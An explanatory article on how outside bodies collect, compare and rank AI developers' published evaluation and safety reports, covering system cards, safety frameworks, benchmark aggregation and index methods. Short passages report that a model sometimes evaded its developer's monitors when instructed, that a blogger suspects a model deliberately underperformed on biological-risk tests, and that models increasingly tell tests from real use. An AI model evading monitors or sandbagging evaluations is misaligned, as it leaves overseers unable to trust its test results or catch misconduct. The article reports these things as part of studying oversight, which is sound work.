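# Third-party collection and comparison of AI developers' safety and performance reports

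## What do AI developers publish about their models, and who collects it?

Third-party monitors of AI developers gather what the companies publish about their own models, make it comparable, check parts of it, and issue rankings or grades. The companies train general-purpose models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Much of the public evidence on how capable or dangerous a new model is comes from the company that built it. That company chooses and runs most of the tests and decides what to publish, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some disclosure.

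### Launch pages, system cards and safety frameworks

Developers usually announce a new model on a launch page, which promotes the model and includes its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, OpenAI claimed scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test).

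Such tables give scores but often little detail about how the tests were run. When OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. These differences don't make the lead false, since the nine missing tasks could have raised or lowered Fable's score. But the maximum setting probably raised Fable's cost, and so widened the cost gap that OpenAI claimed.

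A system card (or model card) is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. It is longer than a launch page and usually more candid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven findings. The most serious is that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which is a drawback because OpenAI relies on reading that reasoning to catch misconduct. When testers instructed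 Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The card gives much less detail on how OpenAI made the model. In a few short paragraphs on data and training, OpenAI mentions diverse datasets and some filtering but doesn't name any dataset or say how much data or computing power it used. This is normal in the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and what happens once people use the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to anyone reading a benchmark table, because a model may have seen the questions during training.

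The figures a card does contain are also hard to use outside that card. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the extra filters that protect the public product, and on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and respond to severe risks from its models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks usually promise that if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, the company will apply given safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, most of which were not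 legally required to.

The system card then reports how a particular model measures against the framework. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 level, which concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic also wrote the thresholds and ran most of the tests.

Frameworks tend to lack terms that would bind the developer under pressure. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, found that the fuller frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A developer can also change its thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) objected that Anthropic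 had narrowed its test for novel weapons. A model had previously met the threshold if it could significantly help an attacker, but now it had to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which is harder to do. Anthropic called the change a revision in the framework but a clarification in the system card, so someone who read only the card might not have realised that the threshold had changed.

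### The outside bodies

Anyone who collects this material needs to know who ran each test. A first-party result is one that the model's developer produced and reported, while a third-party result comes from someone independent of the developer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records which kind each of its stored scores is, because the two can differ in incentives, reproducibility and trustworthiness.

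First-party and third-party results can be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI has reported a score for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of spreadsheet work that belongs to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but a developer's run of an outside test is not independent. Developers' own documents can also include third-party findings. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for that model includes cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Irregular, a security company. Those are outside checks, but readers see them in a document that the developer edits.

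The outside bodies differ mainly in what they do with the evidence.

- **Collecting reported results.** Every Eval Ever is an aggregator, a body that gathers results from many sources and presents them side by side, and its volunteers have assembled scores for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.
- **Running tests and ranking models.** Artificial Analysis puts models through its own set of evaluations and combines the scores into an Intelligence Index; its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) came out on the day GPT-6.2 Astra was launched. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers.
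- **Scoring openness.** The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, gives companies a mark out of 100 for what they disclose.
- **Grading safety practice.** For the AI Safety Index, seven experts give nine companies letter grades on evidence organised under 37 indicators, the individual criteria of the assessment. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how developers manage risk, with their safety frameworks as the main evidence.
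- **Checking from inside.** An audit is a check by outsiders with access to non-public information, made against a stated standard, and the non-profit METR has come near to one at Anthropic: thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how METR tested an early version of a model and estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold, perhaps as much as threefold.

### Measuring a model, a document or a company

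Artificial Analysis ranks models and the Future of Life Institute grades companies, but the press may report either result as a score for "OpenAI".

Testers measure a model by giving it tasks and marking the answers, and they need to identify the model precisely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a tester who tried such tasks on both could report very different scores for the same underlying model.

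Reviewers score a document by checking it against a list of things it should contain. A high score means that the developer has disclosed a great deal, even if the news is bad. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, for example, but the fact itself is worrying. The Transparency Index doesn't quite fit this description because it scores companies, though it bases the scores on what each company has disclosed, much of it about a single flagship model.

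Measuring a company means looking at conduct that no test of a model would reveal. The Future of Life Institute, for example, considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Wan and colleagues argue that measurement in AI has focused on the technology, and that companies should be measured more because their decisions shape it.

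Third-party comparisons can produce considerably different results. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second in the world. In Wan and colleagues' 2025 openness index, OpenAI came second to last among the six companies they had followed since 2023. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on that index, the highest score in the index's history, but is not among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index.

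### From disclosure to changed behaviour

For any of this to affect what developers do, a developer must disclose something, and others must collect it, make it comparable with other developers' disclosures, and verify it. An audience must then react, and the developer must change in response.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework by mid-2026. Other developers stop disclosing information they once published. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A developer may also report a wrong result in good faith. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release.

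Developers revise their reports after publication, so collectors have to track the changes. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. Anyone who copied the figures before then has the wrong ones. OpenAI had already removed a comparison chart from the card, and it later added appendices on other models. A single model family can also have several documents. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the GPT-6 family has a separate card for a cybersecurity version and several addenda and updates. To keep track of changes, Batzner and colleagues log corrections and retractions separately and never overwrite a record.

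Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues cite an older Meta model, LLaMA 65B, for which different sources reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap of almost 15 points arose because the testers used different harnesses, the software and settings for running a test on a model and scoring it.

Outsiders need access to verify what developers report. They can re-run a public benchmark, but not the 54,000 internal coding tasks in the Astra card or OpenAI's safety tests based on its users' conversations. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. Even with access, the answer may be unclear. On biological risk, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements,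 and another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but this is a guess that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the scores alone.

The audience, which includes customers, investors, journalists and governments, gets news of capability much faster than news of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's model had taken first place on the Intelligence Index by a single point; by 17 November two models had passed it. The summer AI Safety Index came out in July, using evidence up to 3 June. The index's most recent grade for OpenAI was therefore already out of date in September, when the company released its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

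Last, the developer has to respond, and it may do so by publishing more without changing anything else, or by changing its promises. The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Some of that movement comes from changes in the index itself. The 2024 edition was the first to ask companies to submit reports, which brought out new information, and the 2025 edition revised the indicators. In the AI Safety Index, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth with a more detailed framework. In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger line, some of them arguing that competitors might not pause.

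## How are published test results gathered and made comparable?

Developers publish test results on launch pages, in system cards and in papers, while other testers publish theirs on leaderboards. These sources use different layouts, and many give only the model's name, the test's name and a number. To compare the results, someone has to put them into a common format and find out how each tester got them. The volunteers behind the aggregator Every Eval Ever do this with a schema, a fixed set of fields for describing a result.

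### From a developer's table to a shared record

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, investigated one such number after users noticed that it didn't match a public leaderboard. Meta had published the higher of LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7%, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Under the schema that Batzner and colleagues describe, a volunteer who copied Meta's score into the database would fill in up to five blocks of information.

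| Block | Contents | Entry for Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and where the volunteer found the result | Run by the model's developer; copied from a paper |
| Model | The model's name, and the service or software it ran on | Meta's LLaMA 65B, plus the software if the paper names it |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and similar choices | Whatever the paper gives; the rest stays blank |
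| Result | The score, the metric, its range and any margin of error | 63.7% accuracy, where higher is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, the model's answer and the mark | None, unless Meta released them |

The evaluator_relationship field in the source block records who ran the test. Meta's score would be marked "first_party". An entry for xAI's Grok 2 in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* is marked "third_party" because an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, ran the test. Grok 2 scored 3.8% accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. A third value, "self", covers tests that the volunteers ran themselves. Readers can use this field to exclude every score that a developer gave its own model.

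Some of the other fields prevent mistakes, even though they look pedantic. For example, a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. Volunteers who don't know the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, must mark it as missing, because filling in a usual value would present a guess as a fact.

Copying results by hand is slow, so the project has converters, programs that translate existing files into the schema. Three read the logs of widely used harnesses: Stanford's HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Volunteers have written others for public leaderboards, including those of Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize. A converter can often extract every question and answer from a harness log, but a leaderboard may contain little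 more than a score.

Software then checks that each submission has the required fields, that each field contains the right type of data, and that any companion file exists. It also warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer reviews the submission before adding it. These steps don't establish that the score is right, because if a volunteer typed 67.3 instead of 63.7, the file would still have the correct form.

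When two results conflict, the database keeps both. LLaMA 65B's two scores, for example, have separate records, each with the name of its harness. If someone submitted a third score without naming a harness, the software would issue a warning, but the maintainers could still accept the record. They plan to handle open disputes in much the same way. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the old record as disputed, link to the argument and invite the developer to submit a new result. They would not rule on which run was correct. This means volunteers don't have to judge commercial disputes, but people who use the data must decide which result to use, and they may decide differently.

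Most people will probably see a score somewhere more convenient than the database. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that sends scores to a model's own Hugging Face page, with a link back to the full record. The tool covers only four benchmarks so far, and it flags any conflict with a score already on the page. Badges distinguish scores submitted by the model's author from those that other people submitted or independently verified. The author can reject submissions or hide results, so a reader who looks only at that page may miss an unfavourable score. The coalition also builds its own pages from the records. Its *How to use Evaluation Cards* lists four signals that these pages give about a result: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability.

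### What the collected records contain

By 4 May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results in 31 reporting formats. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the coverage depends on what researchers chose to test and write up. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by now, has the most results. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

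The count of 22,235 models is probably too high. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most-tested entries includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", each with about 600 results, as well as "Human", the score of people who took the same tests. Merging two spellings of a name is easy, but there are thousands of names to check.

Missing settings are a bigger obstacle to comparison. Nearly every record includes the model's name and a link to a source, but on average across the 31 formats, only 23% of rows include the temperature, 23% the maximum answer length, and 27% the inference platform (the service that ran the model). The platform matters because the same model can produce different answers on different services. Only 3% of rows include the model's size.

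Even those averages overstate how complete the data is, because they give every format equal weight regardless of its size. If one format has 100 rows that all name the platform and another has 9,900 rows that don't, the average over formats is 50%, but only 1% of the rows name the platform. In the database, more than 98% of rows lack a known platform.

Testers could recover the missing details by running everything again, which Batzner and colleagues estimate would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model. They assumed 1,000 short questions per test, answers of about 20 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), and a second model to grade some of the answers. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and agents can work for hours, so the real cost would be far higher.

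### One test name, several scores

The two LLaMA scores show how much the missing details can matter. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question, yet Hugging Face found three ways of marking it in use.

The researchers who created MMLU wrote code that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. A model can get the mark even if it would really have written some other word. HELM requires the model to write the correct letter, so any other word scores nothing. The LM Evaluation Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly. Hugging Face ran all three versions on the same models, with these results in per cent:

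| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B ranks third of these four models under the first two methods and first under the last. The LM Evaluation Harness lowers LLaMA 65B's score but raises GPT-NeoX 20B's, so no fixed adjustment could convert one column into another. EleutherAI's contributors later updated their harness to match the original code, so a record needs to include the harness's version as well as its name.

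The problem with comparing LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores is, if anything, worse with today's agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with another called CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. The newer model was therefore far ahead with Claude Code but behind with CORE-Agent. Readers who saw only the 42.2% score for Opus 4.5, without the name of the scaffold, would badly underrate the model.

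Sometimes testers agree on what the model did and differ only in arithmetic. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Testers add up the model's prediction error over the whole text, divide by the number of units in the text, and take the exponential:

perplexity = e^(total error ÷ number of units)

Some testers calculate perplexity, a measure of prediction error, per token and others per word. A text usually has fewer words than tokens, so dividing the same total error by words gives a higher perplexity. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, while OPT-6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. Llama-2-7B is better on both measures, but comparing its per-word figure with OPT-6.7B's per-token figure would understate its lead.

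One remedy is for a single tester to run every model in the same way. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models did this for MMLU in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) and compared their scores with the developers' own. They gave every model the same five worked examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. They also published the prompts and the models' answers. The exception for Claude points to a limit of this approach. The same prompt may suit one model better than another, and a developer can fairly object that its model does better with a different one.

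### Running the published tests again

The same harness with the same instructions may still give different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran the tests behind the published HELM results for three small, older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks, using their own machines. They converted both sets of results to their schema, matched them question by question, and counted how often the two scores were identical. The questions matched in 39 of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark.

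The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, a test in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new runs each used 1,000 pairs of listings, with the same identification numbers and the same random seed, yet they had no pair in common. A change in pandas, a common data-processing library, had put the rows in a different order, so HELM's sampling procedure picked different ones. If the researchers had matched results by identification number, they would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions. They avoided this by matching results by the text of each question and its correct answer.

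On a reasoning test, the published score for Pythia-6.9B was zero, while the new run gave a low but nonzero score. The published file contained only empty answers. The model had written something each time, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software discarded the text that followed and scored an empty answer. The published run used a commercial hosting service and the new one used local software, which probably explains why the answers began differently.

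A third discrepancy can be explained without any error. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test's instructions set a high temperature, so answers vary from run to run. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the probability that two independent runs are both right or both wrong is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.04, this is about 92%. The calculation is simplified, because some questions are easier than others and the two runs stored different numbers of answers, but chance alone should produce a good deal of disagreement.

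Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia-6.9B, remained unexplained. The study covered only three models, all far weaker than current ones, so it can't establish how often published scores are wrong. But it shows that a respected public source can contain a wrong score, and that researchers may need the individual answers to find it. With only the averages, they would have seen a zero and concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task.

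### Tests that developers leave out

All these repairs apply only to published results, and a developer can also gain by leaving results out. Suppose developer A reports scores of 90 and 80 on two tests and omits a third, while developer B reports 88, 82 and 40 on all three. A's average is 85 and B's is 70, but both average 85 on the two tests they share, so A's whole lead comes from the missing score. If A had also reported a 40 on the third test, their averages would be equal.

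An aggregator has no good way to fill in A's missing score. Comparing the developers only on the shared tests discards B's 40, which may be the most important number in the table. Counting the missing score as zero treats a developer that never ran the test like one that ran it and hid the result. Anyone who combines many tests into a single index faces the same choice. B can also raise its average from 70 to 85 by leaving the third test out of its report. The sound solution is for an outsider to run that test on A's model, if both are available.

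Developers report capability much more consistently than safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked at seven well-known models of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but most results were missing for public tests of bias, factual accuracy, resistance to misuse and similar matters. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these safety tests. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards.

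A developer with an empty cell may still have tested its model for safety. As Stanford HAI acknowledges, the companies run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely report the results on a shared set of benchmarks. They may also have good reasons to avoid the public tests, since a measure of fairness that works for a hiring tool may make little sense in a clinic. Readers can compare the seven models on coding but hardly on safety. The best-known outside evaluators, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena, also concentrate mostly on capability.

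A larger survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It left out biological weapons and other severe risks, so its findings don't apply to the parts of a system card that cover those. The survey scored each source from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 if the source didn't address the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

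Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party sources. The gap is real, but the method probably exaggerates it. The researchers searched for third-party studies by topic, so a study of bias entered the sample because it tested for bias, while a developer's general report scored 0 on every topic it skipped. The developers' average should also be read with caution. Reuel and colleagues give the same figure, 0.77, for release reports from academic developers alone and lower figures for every other sector, including 0.56 for companies, so the overall average presumably covers a somewhat different set of reports. All these scores measure the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if the report described it fully.

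Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, but only 8% of their reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, although the first figure rests on only four models. Meta used to report on bias in detail, but the report on its latest release in the sample mentioned it only vaguely. However, the average over all seven topics rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

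In ten interviews, people who worked for developers gave some reasons for the gaps in reporting. Some said that several topics lack good tests and that small organisations lack the staff to run them. Others said that developers sometimes choose not to test or report. One said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that such evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product or if regulation requires them. That would explain the attention to hate speech, which can embarrass a company and its business customers. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the decline in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown that they could produce the figures.

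Third parties can supply some of the information that developers leave out. They can test a public model for bias or offensive content without the developer's help, although they mostly test popular American and Chinese models. But they depend on the developer for facts they can't work out from a model's answers, such as how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned.

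## How are many test results turned into one ranking?

Even if an outsider ran every test on every model, so that no developer could gain by leaving out a result, someone would still have to decide how much each test should count. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, Epoch AI statistically estimates each model's ability, and Arena uses its users' votes. These methods can rank the same models differently, and a developer can sometimes rise in a ranking without building a better model.

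### Weighted averages: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use since November 2026 (v5.0.1) combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from long business projects | 15% |
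| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks through the command line | 15% |
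| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) without making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

If *s* is a model's score on a test and *w* is the weight of that test, the index is

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, worked out category scores for Mistral Large 4 in early November 2026. They were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Weighted equally, they average about 26, which matches the total Artificial Analysis published. A ranker who gave knowledge work 40% and each other category 20% would get 29 from the same results. There is no correct set of weights, since a law firm and a physics department would reasonably want different ones.

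A test's stated weight is also an imperfect guide to its influence. If every model scores about 95% on a test, the test hardly affects the ranking, however large its weight. For AA-Briefcase the influence depends on a conversion. The test produces an Elo rating, a type of score that comes from chess, and Artificial Analysis turns it into a fraction with this formula:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000

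Artificial Analysis cuts off test scores below 0 or above 1. It divides Elo points by 2000, so a gain of 100 points adds 0.05 to the test score. Because the test has a weight of 15%, that gain adds 0.75 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points, although the table would still list the weight as 15%.

Part of that Elo rating comes from AI judges, which compare two models' work and choose the better one. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash judges each comparison, and all three come from companies in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce the advantage that any one of them might give to models from its own family. This is better than relying on one judge, but companies with no model on the panel, such as Meta, could not benefit from that kind of favoritism.

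A ranking also needs a rule for which setting of a model to use. Artificial Analysis has given GPT-6 Astra five scores, from 43 at low reasoning effort to 57 at maximum. Most headlines use the maximum score, but a customer who pays for low effort gets a model that scored 14 points lower.

### The same model under two versions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the index was at v4.1.1. Artificial Analysis released v4.2 the next day and v4.3 within a week. The v4.1.1 scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, and the v4.3 scores from Artificial Analysis.

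| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

The new tests were harder and every model's score fell, so Astra's drop from 61 to 53 doesn't mean it got worse. The change in order matters more. Astra went from fourth of these five models to a tie for first, and its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6.

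The results on the new tests explain much of this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced an easier version of the same test and counted for 10% of v4.3. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%, which accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead. AA-Omniscience's measure of made-up answers, which counts for 5%, contributed another two points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts Sol's hallucination rate at 92% and Astra's at 51%.

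Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that was one component of v4.3. In v5.0, Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA and three other tests from the index and changed several weights. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later gave Astra a score of 57. Plotting 61, 53 and 57 on one chart would show a decline and a recovery that didn't happen.

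Version 4.2 came out the day after a launch in which the index had put Astra almost level with Sol, and that timing invites suspicion. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had spent months planning the changes for v5 and had held updates back to keep the index stable through recent launches, but decided that rapid progress called for an interim update. That is plausible, and not every update reorders the models. A minor one in August left the rankings largely unchanged, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Still, a ranker that changes its tests after seeing a new model's scores may favour tests that confirm its impression of the model, even unintentionally. Publishing the tests and weights before a major launch would largely remove that doubt.

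New versions also make older models hard to rank. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis, only 15 had a v5.0 total in early November. That month, the website Globaia switched its chart of AI progress from the Artificial Analysis index to Epoch's because v5 covered only the newest models.

### A common scale for models and tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, one of the developers that Epoch ranks, funded the work. The method gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and predicts the model's score on the test:

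predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. Each test also has a slope, α. The larger α is, the faster the predicted score climbs as ability increases.

The curve shows why a test stops distinguishing between models once they become too good for it. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, at 0 and its slope at 1. They estimated abilities of 2.28 for OpenAI's o1 and 2.51 for its successor, o3. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 90.7% and 92.5%, a gap of less than two points. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.4, it predicts 47.0% and 52.7%, a gap about three times as large.

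The method can also compare models that have no test in common. Suppose one model scored 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. An older model took only the easy test and scored 50%, and a newer one took only the hard test and scored 60%. The first model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is. If both tests have a slope of 1, the newer model is rated 3.2 units above the older one, and the formula predicts that it would score 96% on the easy test.

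A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It starts with rough values and adjusts them to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of theirs was empty. They left out any model with results on three tests or fewer because that was too little evidence to estimate its position.

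The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so someone has to fix the scale by convention. Globaia reports that Epoch's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can move an old model's score by a few points. Unlike Artificial Analysis after v5, Epoch keeps old and new models on one scale.

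The main weakness is the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A buyer who mainly needs code might therefore choose the wrong model from the overall list.

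Despite this, the single number predicts results outside the tests that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Their ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual tests with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models, which is too few for much confidence.

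Problems in the source scores also affect the index. Epoch ran some of the tests itself in a consistent way and took other scores from outside, often produced with different scaffolds. If one developer's models tend to be tested with a better scaffold, the index will overstate their ability relative to other models.

### Human votes: Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, avoids fixed questions. Users enter any prompt they like, and they can declare a tie if neither answer is better. Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and takes account of whom it faced. If ties are left aside and the ratings are on the usual Elo scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

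P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. For a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50 ÷ 400, or −0.125, and 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75. The probability is 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%, so the lower-rated model would still win 43 of every 100 comparisons. A 100-point lead raises the probability to 64%.

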